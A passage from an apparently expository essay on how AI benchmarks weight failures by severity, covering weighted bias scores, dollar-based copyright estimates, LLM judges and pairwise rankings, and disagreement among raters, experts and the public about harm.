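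They report that weighting changed the ranking substantially, and their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 60.3 unweighted and 47.5 weighted. But the published "unweighted" scores aren't averages of the 12 datasets. For all eight models, they match the score on a single dataset, a test of stereotypes called BBQ. The table gives the plain averages for the top five models, where a higher score means less bias:

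| Model | Published "unweighted" score | Plain average of the 12 datasets | Published weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.5 |

GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without the weights. Among all eight models, the weights reverse the order of only two adjacent pairs, with o4-mini overtaking GPT-4.1-mini and the smallest of Meta's three LLaMA models overtaking the largest. The effect is small partly because half of the datasets are in the severe group, so the 3:2:1 weighting raises that group's share of the total weight only from half to two-thirds.

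The weights still decide who comes first if someone makes them steep enough. To find out how steep, keep the other two weights at 2 and 1, call the severe weight s and add up each model's scores, which run from 0 to 1 on each dataset:

Claude 4: 3.57s + 2 × 1.88 + 1.86 = 3.57s + 5.62

o4-mini: 3.86s + 2 × 1.45 + 1.35 = 3.86s + 4.25

Claude 4 leads o4-mini when the severe weight s is below about 4.7, and o4-mini leads above that. o4-mini is ahead of GPT-4.1-mini only when s is above about 2.5. The published order of the top three therefore holds when s is between about 2.5 and 4.7. The team's choice of 3 is inside that range, but the medical benchmark's 24:8:1 weights and the translation scale's 25:5:1 weights would both put o4-mini first.

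Some comparisons don't depend on the weights of the three groups. Claude 4 beats GPT-4.1-mini in every group, though only narrowly in the severe one, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. If evaluators published these ranges, readers wouldn't have to accept the 3:2:1 weighting. A reader who thinks severe bias matters ten times as much as mild bias could see that o4-mini should come first.

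A range test can't correct problems in the scores that the weights multiply. Mekky and colleagues score each model relative to the other seven on the same dataset, so a small difference can lower a model's score a lot when the others barely differ. On one mental health dataset, mentioning a writer's gender, origin or age changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.10. On another, similar changes moved LLaMA 3B's accuracy by an average of 11.2 points, mostly because it refused to answer, but it scored 0.20. Both datasets have a weight of 3, so GPT-4.1 lost more points for a much smaller disparity.

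### Money as a severity scale

Money avoids the problem of unequal steps, because a loss of $2 million is exactly twice a loss of $1 million. Yu and colleagues use it in the copyright estimate described earlier, which assumes a fairly small service with 1,000 daily users who each ask ten questions. The running total shows what each factor does:

| Factor | Estimate | Source of the estimate | Running total |
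|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 3.65 million a year | Assumed number of users | 3.65 million queries |
| Attempts to trick the model | 1% of queries | WildChat conversations | 36,500 attempts |
| Failures | 0.6% of attempts | GPT-4 Turbo's results on HarmBench's copyright prompts | 219 failures |
| Lawsuits | 0.2% of failures | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices | 0.44 lawsuits |
| Damages | $31,591 per lawsuit | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 | $13,800 |

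The team's own result, roughly $10,000 a year, is lower because they round the factors to powers of ten. They present it as an illustration and suggest that others use their own figures. The amount would be 1,000 times as large for a service with a million daily users.

The last two factors set the severity of a failure. Multiplying a 0.2% chance of a lawsuit by $31,591 gives about $63, the importance weight of one infringing answer. This weight measures the company's loss. An author whose work the chatbot reproduces may lose sales, but the estimate includes nothing for that author unless there is a lawsuit. If authors became half as likely to sue, the estimated severity would fall by half, even if the chatbot copied just as much of their work.

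The lawsuits that do count are also a poor measure of what authors lose, because the awards are statutory damages, which American courts can grant without proof of actual loss. The estimate treats every lawsuit as ending in a typical award, although some fail or settle, and it leaves out the company's legal fees. The 0.2% is also rough. It is 3,944 federal lawsuits a year divided by around two million takedown notices, which are requests to remove material from a website. Many infringements never lead to a notice, and a chatbot's answer in a private conversation is especially unlikely to lead to one.

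A company deciding whether to spend $50,000 a year on a copyright filter needs an estimate of its own liability. The same figure would be a bad weight in a public safety score, because it would leave out harm to people who can't sue or don't know they have been harmed. *First, do NOHARM* instead required its doctors to rate medical harm to the patient and ignore financial costs. Adding the two kinds of severity together would require a dollar value for a patient's injury, which neither paper provides.

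### Borrowing a scale from another field

Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders learn from fields with established severity scales, such as trauma medicine, which has the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and computer security, which has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage that could do. Like pageviews, a public scale is hard to adjust in favour of a particular model, and it lets different teams compare results.

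Computer security experts have criticised CVSS, and some of their objections also apply to AI benchmarks. One is that organisations use the base score as a measure of risk, though it describes only the flaw, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how important the affected computer is. Another is that CVSS turns labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers without good evidence that the distances between those numbers are right.

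Those distances matter if someone uses the scores as multipliers. CVSS rates a flaw medium at 4.0 to 6.9 and critical at 9.0 to 10.0, so weighting by score would make a critical flaw count between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much as a medium one. SecCodeBench-V2, the test of secure coding described in the first section, counts it four times as much.

A borrowed severity scale may supply categories but no numbers. Mekky and colleagues base their levels partly on the EU's AI Act, which classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. The Act's list includes decisions about access to education, but the team gives education a weight of 2 because a student who gets a badly chosen explanation will have other teachers and lessons. That is reasonable for their test, in which models choose how difficult an explanation to give a student. The Act doesn't specify how much worse one use is than another, so the team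 chose the weights of 3 and 2 themselves.

*First, do NOHARM* takes its definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm from the World Health Organization and adds its own multipliers. *LQM* borrows its multipliers as well, from a translation-quality scale published in 2014. A critical error in *LQM* therefore counts as much as 25 minor ones, whether the text is a film review or an allergy warning.

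## Letting a language model judge what is important

Evaluators who don't want to choose multipliers can leave the choice to an LLM judge, a language model that grades, classifies or ranks things. The AI Incident Tracker uses one to rate severity. A judge can label the important items or pick the more important of two. Evaluators can also count what several models mention without asking them what is important.

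### Labelling the facts that matter

FActScore, a common measure of accuracy in long answers, works like the test on rivers, disasters and cars. The score is the share of an answer's factual claims that a source supports, and every claim counts equally. A model that gets the number of planets wrong but describes each planet correctly still scores well.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, propose a set of metrics called VITAL to fix this. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question. The prompt tells it to ignore whether the claim is true, so a wrong answer to the question still counts as vital. The main metric is:

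VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims

Vital claims therefore have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A stricter version flags the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support.

To test the metrics, the team built VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions with three answers each. GPT-4o wrote a normal answer, then made one copy without the most important fact and another with that fact changed. In an answer about Geronimo, for example, the changed copy makes him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, the results were:

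| Measure | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

A wrong key fact lowers an answer's FActScore by 6 points and its VITAL precision by 24, mostly because VITAL divides by a smaller number. A normal answer has about 22 claims, of which about four are vital, so one error lowers the score by around 5 points when all claims are counted and around 25 when only the vital ones are.

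Neither precision measure detects a missing key fact, because both check only what the answer contains. VITAL's separate recall measure, which covers facts that a good answer should include, fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing. The metrics are also less useful for open-ended requests, such as for a biography, where no single fact is the answer. On those requests, a wrong key fact lowered VITAL precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5.

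The strict version flagged 45% of the normal answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since the normal answers are simply what GPT-4o wrote and may contain errors. But a developer who investigated every flag would have to check nearly half of all normal answers.

GPT-4o also chose which fact to change and which claims to call vital, so the test partly measures how consistent GPT-4o's judgments are. Wanner and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect different results from another model, but they didn't try one. The labels can also shift between versions of an answer, as their own example shows. In an unaltered answer about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labelled as "okay" the claim that the duo wrote the song for Whitney Houston. In the copy with the wrong songwriters, it labelled the same claim "vital", which raised its weight from 0 to 1.

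VITAL measures how relevant a claim is to the question, which can differ greatly from how much harm an error would do. If someone asks who discovered a drug and the answer mentions a wrong dose in passing, the claim about the dose would probably get the lowest label. The team also considered giving every claim a graded weight, but concluded that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

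### Counting what several models mention

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights each fact by how many models mention it, without asking any model what is important. The method collects answers to the same question from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus, splits the answers into facts and merges the duplicates. A fact gets a weight of 4 if all three models mention it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. The idea comes from the Pyramid Method, which weights a fact by how many human-written summaries include it.

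Suppose an answer contains one fact that all three models mention and three facts that only one mentions. The weights add up to 10. If only the first fact is wrong, the answer's weighted precision is 60%, and if only one of the others is wrong, it is 80%. Without weights, it would be 75% in both cases. These weights vary much less than VITAL's, because a fact that every model mentions counts only twice as much as one that a single model mentions.

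Ning and colleagues checked the method by having two people with undergraduate degrees rate models' answers to 50 questions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the final weighted score, which combines precision and recall. Judging by the published p-value, this correlation was calculated from only nine data points, one for each model tested, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers don't give the correlation for an unweighted score, so readers can't tell from this check whether the weights helped.

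Counting mentions makes most sense when the sources are independent. Three people who each put the same fact in a summary have made three separate decisions, but three language models may have learned from much of the same text. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what 13 models kept when they shortened a document. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree with each other more than with other companies' models. Using models from three companies may therefore add less independent judgement than it seems. If only one of the three mentions a drug's dangerous side effect and all three mention its brand name, the brand name gets twice the weight.

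### Turning choices between pairs into scores

People often agree on which of two harms is worse even when they score them differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters scored how harmful a set of prompts was. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. This is a good reason to ask a judge for comparisons instead of scores.

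*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses the model under audit to rank the topics it refuses to discuss. Given two topics, such as "car accidents" and "racist statements", the model picks the one that is more restricted, taboo or sensitive in a conversation with users.

Comparing every pair would take too long, so the team draws pairs at random. The simplest ranking counts each topic's wins, but a topic can rank high by luck if it mostly meets weak opponents. The team repeated the ranking with ten random draws and measured agreement between the results using Kendall's tau. Counting wins gave a tau of 0.694, so about 15% of pairs changed order from one draw to another. Elo ratings, which come from chess and give more credit for beating a strong opponent, raised tau to 0.767. Giving every topic the same number of comparisons raised it further,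 to 0.816, so only about 9% of pairs changed order.

These checks show that the model gives similar rankings when asked again, but not that anyone else would agree with those rankings. The ranking would also make a poor set of harm weights, because the model was asked about taboos rather than harm. Car accidents, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but few people would call them taboo.

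Another way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each topic a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of the judge picking topic i over topic j is:

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose a language model has to judge whether mistakes about drug doses, phishing or film trivia are worst. It compares each pair 30 times, perhaps with different wording.

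| Comparison | Wins for the first topic | Share | Share predicted by strengths of 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses over phishing | 20 of 30 | 67% | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Phishing over film trivia | 20 of 30 | 67% | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| Drug doses over film trivia | 24 of 30 | 80% | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Strengths of 4 for drug doses, 2 for phishing and 1 for film trivia fit these results exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Real choices rarely fit any set of strengths exactly. When they don't, the usual method finds the strengths at which each topic's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which here is 44 out of 60 for drug doses.

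The 4:2:1 strengths can't be used directly as importance weights, because they measure how reliably the judge prefers one topic to another, not how much worse it is. A perfectly consistent judge would always call 1,000 deaths worse than 999, and would also always call 1,000 deaths worse than one. Both win rates would be 100%, so they don't show that the second difference is far larger. If drug doses had won all 60 of their comparisons, no finite strength would have fitted the results. To convert strengths into weights, an evaluator needs a further rule that can't come from the comparisons.

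Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *UtilityBench* to weight errors by their consequences. LLM judges look at four test questions at a time and pick the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. These two picks settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. The team fits a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and converts each question's strength into a cost, L.

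The test has 15,000 questions, half of which have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A model gets 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, loses L points for a wrong answer and loses 2 for a needless refusal. If a question has an answer and p is the model's chance of getting it right, the model should answer when:

p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1)

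If the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, a model should answer when it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the penalty is 20, it needs at least an 86% chance. The judges' weights therefore determine how cautious a model has to be on each question to do well.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first among 20 models, with a score of 0.823 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730, even though it answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini only 62%. Lei and colleagues see this as a gap between solving problems and making responsible decisions. But Sol refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 92% for Gemini, so a plain average of each model's two percentages also puts Gemini ahead, by 77% to 69%. Across all 20 models, the plain average has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the weighted score, so the ranking would probably look much the same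 without the judges' weights. The largest exception is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranks 13th on the plain average and 19th on the weighted score.

### Popularity in models' judgements

People overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, according to psychological research that *CogBias* (2026) reviews. Language models learn from what people write, so they may overestimate the same hazards. If so, an evaluator who replaced pageviews with an LLM judge would still be weighting partly by salience.

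Researchers can usually only guess what a model has read, but the training text of the OLMo models is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. They counted how often it mentions 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They then had two OLMo models judge how popular each one was, first with a score from 0 to 1,000 and then by choosing between pairs, which they converted into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. For the larger OLMo model, the rank correlations with the number of mentions were:

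| | All 2,000 | The 1,000 least mentioned | The 1,000 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Model's direct scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Model's choices between pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations across all 2,000 names are high partly because the team kept only the most and least mentioned names from a larger sample. Within each half, the correlations are much weaker. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than Wikipedia's pageviews. Their table can't establish this, because all its comparisons are with the training text and none are between the judgements and pageviews.

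*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* used a different measure of familiarity, the probability a model assigns to a name without any context. This measure doesn't require access to the training text. The paper reports a mean rank correlation of 0.70 between familiarity and pageviews across 22 models, with a range from 0.51 to 0.85, but the 22 published values average 0.67.

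The same paper tested whether popularity affects models' answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67.3% right when the wrong options were less popular than the correct one, and 58.7% when they were more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. But across the 22 open models and four sets of questions, average accuracy was almost the same, at 43.3% with less popular wrong options and 43.8% with more popular ones. The paper suggests that very famous wrong options are sometimes easier to rule out. Popularity affects some models' answers, but less uniformly than the paper's title implies.

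Both studies concern popularity, and neither asked a model to judge harm. The researchers asked the OLMo models how popular something was, so they were asking for answers that followed popularity. It is plausible that LLM judges also overrate the harm of famous hazards, but this is an inference, and there is some evidence against a simple version of it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that how often documents covered a topic didn't by itself predict how much priority models gave it. Only 26% of the medical abstracts in the study reported adverse effects, but when they did, the models' summaries consistently kept some of that information. However, the study measured frequency within 200 abstracts, not in the models' training text.

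Researchers could directly test whether fame influences LLM judges by asking them to compare hazards where the less famous one did more harm. In the Wikipedia data, for example, the Vrancea earthquake did more harm than the more famous Lituya Bay earthquake. Across many such pairs, a judge influenced by fame would pick the more famous hazard too often.

### How closely models agree with people

The 2025 study of salience also asked 18 experts, including physicians and astrophysicists, to rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. Models' ratings of the same questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.53. The models' summaries matched the experts' ratings less well, with an average correlation of 0.24. For example, all three physicians gave a trial's statistically significant results the top rating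 of 5, but the models' summaries gave those results a priority equivalent to only 2.5.

The paper calls this a weak match. However, the experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.37 across the four fields, ranging from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings. GPT-4o therefore seems to have agreed with a typical expert at least as closely as another expert would. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

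Models can also disagree with people about which kind of error is worse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 university students and several models score picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one mistake about a person's age or gender, or about the colour or type of their clothes. The students scored descriptions with the wrong colour 16 points lower than those with the wrong age, while GPT-4o scored them about 2 points higher. Of the four models in the detailed comparison, only ByteDance's Doubao agreed with the students that colour mistakes were worse. Human rankings also vary, as the students considered gender mistakes the worst, whereas people in a similar experiment in 2020 considered colour mistakes the worst. These scores are also judgements of quality rather than harm.

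Studies of harm show better agreement when the differences are large. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 rate hazards from 1 to 10. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, but the hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, and in half of the pairs they were at least two levels apart. A third model, GPT-5.2, compared every pair of hazards from different levels and agreed with the order 84% of the time. None of these checks tests whether the ratings accurately measure how much worse one hazard is than another, which a weight has to express.

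Judges do less well on individual conversations. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity ratings of 100 mental-health conversations with two experts' verdicts on whether the counsellor's behaviour was harmful. The model and the experts agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, which the paper describes as strong alignment. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Such a gap arises when most of the conversations are harmful, because a judge that called every one harmful would still agree with the experts most of the time. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that LLM judges of safety agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, but less than 60% on self-harm. A judge's average accuracy can therefore overstate its performance on the categories an evaluator wants to weight heavily.

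Some differences between models' and people's judgments seem systematic. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were far more concerned than people about risks to morality and health. An evaluator who used those models to decide how much each failure matters would probably give failures of these kinds more weight than ordinary people would, although people may worry too little about them.

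Models can also replace the expert panel in a Delphi study. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the factors that make up the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human ones did, so a reader could mistake their narrow range for certainty. They also sometimes estimated that AI able to do a harder hacking task would help attackers less than AI able to do an easier one, whereas the human experts' estimates of risk rose steadily with task difficulty.

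### The case for LLM judges

Even an imperfect judge may be worth using if the alternative is to give every failure the same weight. Saeri and colleagues needed a large panel of experts to rate 24 risks, while the judges in *UtilityBench* set costs for 15,000 questions. No panel of experts would do that for each new benchmark. Comparing every pair of items can still take many prompts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Mozafari and colleagues needed about 4.8 million prompts with 400 names of each type, and estimated that 5,000 of each would take 750 million. Using random pairs or groups of four requires considerably fewer prompts.

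A model judge can also apply one standard to every item, whereas human raters can get tired and interpret the scale differently from one another. This matters when experts disagree as much as they did about the severity of AI incidents. But a judge's consistency depends on the model and on how the evaluator asks. In the 2025 study of salience, the models' direct ratings had an average correlation of only 0.45 between repeated runs, though GPT-4o's had 0.76. To measure consistency, an evaluator only needs to run the same prompt several times with the items in a different order. Even when runs or models agree closely, they may share the same mistake.

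The last advantage is that anyone can inspect the prompt. Wanner's and Rager's teams both print their prompts in full. A critic can see that Rager's prompt treats "restricted" and "taboo" as the same thing, replace both words with "harmful" and run the ranking again. Bringing back a panel of experts to ask them a slightly different question would be much harder.

Still, a published prompt shows only what the evaluator asked, not why the model answered as it did. Asking the model to explain itself may not help much. In the study of salience, how important models said information was had an average correlation of only 0.33 with how they prioritized it in their own summaries. The prompt also becomes less useful if the company withdraws the model. Evaluators can prepare for this by publishing every choice the model made, so that others can recalculate the weights and compare a sample of the choices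 with their own.

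## Whose view of harm the weights express

When evaluators publish an LLM judge's choices, critics can replace them with their own but may not agree with one another. They may disagree about facts, such as how often a failure hurts someone and how many people it hurts, or about values, such as how bad a death is compared with a loss of privacy. More evidence can settle disagreements about facts but may not help resolve those about values.

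### Two disagreements in one number

Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes gives a wrong drug dose and sometimes shows a patient's records to a stranger. Anna, Ben and Chloe each decide how much a dosing error should count if a leak counts as 1. To do this, each multiplies the chance that a dosing error kills someone by the number of leaks they consider as bad as one death.

| | Deaths per 10,000 dosing errors | Leaks as bad as one death | Weight of a dosing error |
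|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 20,000 | 2 |

Ben and Chloe both choose a weight of 2, but for different reasons. If a hospital study found ten deaths per 10,000 errors, Chloe would raise her weight to 20 and Ben would keep his at 2. Researchers could find out how many deaths the errors cause. Philosophers dispute whether there is a correct exchange rate between leaks and deaths, but counting deaths won't reveal one.

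An evaluator who asks only for an overall weight can't tell Ben from Chloe. Even a survey that asks for probabilities can contain value judgements, as when Saeri and colleagues put a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths.

### Where raters disagree

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for requests to AI assistants that people disagree about. They started with 5,692 prompts from AIR 2024, the benchmark behind the Claude 3 Haiku example, and had a DeepSeek model write versions of each at 11 levels, from harmless to plainly harmful. One set runs from a question about buying a gun legally to a request for a smuggling guide. They then used a search algorithm to pick 150 of the 62,612 resulting prompts, covering many kinds of harm, and set it to draw 84% of them from the middle five levels.

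One hundred Americans rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. They largely agreed about extreme cases. Three plainly harmful prompts, which the team added as a check, averaged 92, and three harmless ones averaged 7. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle levels, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. The team chose prompts likely to divide people, so the results overstate how much people disagree about ordinary requests.

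People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation didn't help predict ratings on their own, though some mattered slightly for particular topics. White raters, for instance, reacted a little more strongly than others to prompts involving harm to children.

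All these traits together, including psychological measures such as empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The team notes that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between prompts. Even so, GPT-4.1 predicted individuals' ratings of new prompts better from their own past ratings than from the panel's averages. It missed by about 25 points after seeing the panel's average ratings of 100 prompts, and by about 20 after seeing the individual's own ratings instead. An evaluator who balances a panel by age, gender and politics may therefore still miss much of the range of opinion.

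The ratings also combine factual beliefs with values. Someone who gives the self-harm question a 60 may think it will probably do mild harm, or that it will very occasionally lead to a death. The study can't show which disagreements would disappear if everyone had the same evidence.

Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular items. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Women gave a higher harm score than men 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Black raters gave a higher score than White raters 57% of the time, and the youngest raters gave a higher score than the oldest 50.3% of the time.

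The team then simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, between 24 and 28 (about 6%) would probably fail with a panel of South Asian, Latino or Black raters but pass with a panel of everyone else. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests as one reason that women and non-White raters may be more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict them.

Ratings also vary with where raters live. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reviewed 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' countries and their demographics. In six of the eight, a country's cultural zone helped predict ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The zones come from a long-running survey that places countries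 on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression.

They next divided the raters into four cultural groups and looked for items that a majority of only one group would probably call unsafe. These made up about 10% of items in most datasets, or about 3% under a stricter test. For example, an angry comment about the Catholic Church offended all five raters from one group and none of the eight from another. Some of these splits may be due to chance, because a group could have as few as three raters. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 10% of unsafe items, but the figure in its table is a share of all items, so the share of unsafe items that a less varied panel would miss must be higher.

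Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but countries differed considerably over which content was worst. This gives some support to steep multipliers such as 25:5:1 over 3:2:1, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which failures should get the highest weight.

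### How averaging treats a minority

When raters disagree, someone has to turn their answers into one weight. In the hypothetical comparison from the first section, model A wins if the weight for severe failures is above 3, and model B wins if it is below 3. Suppose that, of ten people asked to choose the weight, eight say 1 and two say 24.

| Way of combining the answers | Weight on severe failures | Better model |
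|---|---|---|
| Median, the middle answer | 1 | B |
| Each person divides 100 points between mild and severe, then the points are averaged | 1.5 | B |
| Geometric mean | 1.9 | B |
| Mean | 5.6 | A |
| Average of the two groups' answers | 12.5 | A |
| Highest answer | 24 | A |

Now suppose the two people are blind, and the severe failure is a wrong description of a road crossing. The other eight can see the road, so the failure can't hurt them. The two people it can hurt could raise their answer from 24 to 24,000, and the median would still be 1.

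The mean gives blind panelists some influence, but less as the panel becomes more representative of the population. If two members of a panel of 100 were blind and everyone else said 1, the mean would be 1.46 and model B would win again. A representative panel can therefore be a bad way to protect a small group.

The mean is also easy to manipulate. If one of the two blind raters had said 1,000 instead of 24, the mean would have jumped from 5.6 to 103. Having each rater divide 100 points prevents this, because everyone has the same number of points.

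The mean also depends on how the survey words the question. Suppose it fixed the weight of a severe failure at 1 and asked how much a mild one should count. The same eight people would say 1 and the other two would say 1/24, for a mean of 0.81. Severe failures would then count only 1.24 times as much as mild ones, and model B would win, though nobody had changed their mind. The geometric mean gives a ratio of 1.9 with either wording.

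Majority voting, which works like a median for yes-or-no questions, is common in safety testing. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe". The majority's verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the expert's verdict was "unsafe", so a majority vote would have passed them. In 4%, only the majority's verdict was "unsafe". Not all of these disagreements were about harm, since the questions also covered breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand.

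Taking the highest answer protects minorities best, but it also lets any group give a failure heavy weight simply because it disapproves. If an evaluator had counted the comment about the Catholic Church as unsafe because one cultural group objected, a model could lose points for criticizing a powerful institution. The blind raters have a stronger claim because the failure would injure them. The evaluator has to judge whether a group faces injury or only disapproves, because an averaging formula cannot make that distinction.

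Li and colleagues favour systems that adapt to each user's own view of harm, which would avoid averaging. This makes sense when only the user bears the consequences, but it doesn't work for fake sexual images, because the person who asks for one usually isn't the person in it.

### The older argument about experts and the public

Some people would give more say to those who know most about a hazard, even when others outnumber them. Risk researchers debated this long before anyone weighted an AI benchmark. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. Experts in risk assessment ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

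The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. Laypeople could also estimate deaths fairly well, but their judgements of risk depended more on other things, which Slovic grouped into two factors. One was dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfair in whom they hurt. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

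The US Environmental Protection Agency found a similar split in *Unfinished Business*, also from 1987. About 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by cancer risk, other health risks, damage to nature and damage to things like property. They compared their rankings with opinion polls. Staff considered indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, a serious risk, but the public worried little about it. The public worried much more than the staff did about hazardous waste sites. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's rankings.

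On one reading, the public was wrong, and people died as a result, because money that the agency spent on waste sites couldn't go towards reducing radon. People also tend to fear what gets publicity, such as terrorism, which the news covers heavily. An AI developer who fixed the most frightening failures first might likewise put off less dramatic but deadly ones, such as dosing errors.

Slovic replied that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error", because people care about things that a count of deaths leaves out. Radon under a house is natural and the owner can test for it, whereas a company that buries chemicals near a town imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and may get nothing in return. The agency's staff acknowledged that they hadn't considered whether risks were voluntary or fair. AI raises similar questions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026),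 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to systems that scan people's faces in public without their consent. Such a system may injure nobody, so an evaluator who counted only injuries would give it almost no weight.

Separating facts from values makes these positions easier to reconcile. Specialists should have more say about how many people a failure kills, because public fear is a poor substitute for a measured death rate. But nobody can measure how much consent matters, and knowing about radon or language models gives nobody special authority on that question.

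Death estimates for an unfamiliar hazard are uncertain, so even someone who cares only about deaths might want extra caution until there is better evidence. Dread already includes the potential for catastrophe, so an evaluator who multiplied expected deaths by dread would count large disasters twice.

In practice, people find it hard to separate facts from values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safer. Studies of nuclear waste and nanotechnology also found that differences in knowledge didn't fully explain why experts and the public disagreed. In one survey, people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, so teaching the public about AI might not bring their views closer to those of experts.

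### The same AI risks, two audiences

Brauner's team asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do, such as deciding court cases or diagnosing disease. The experts considered these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall, so the two groups would probably disagree even if they agreed on the risks.

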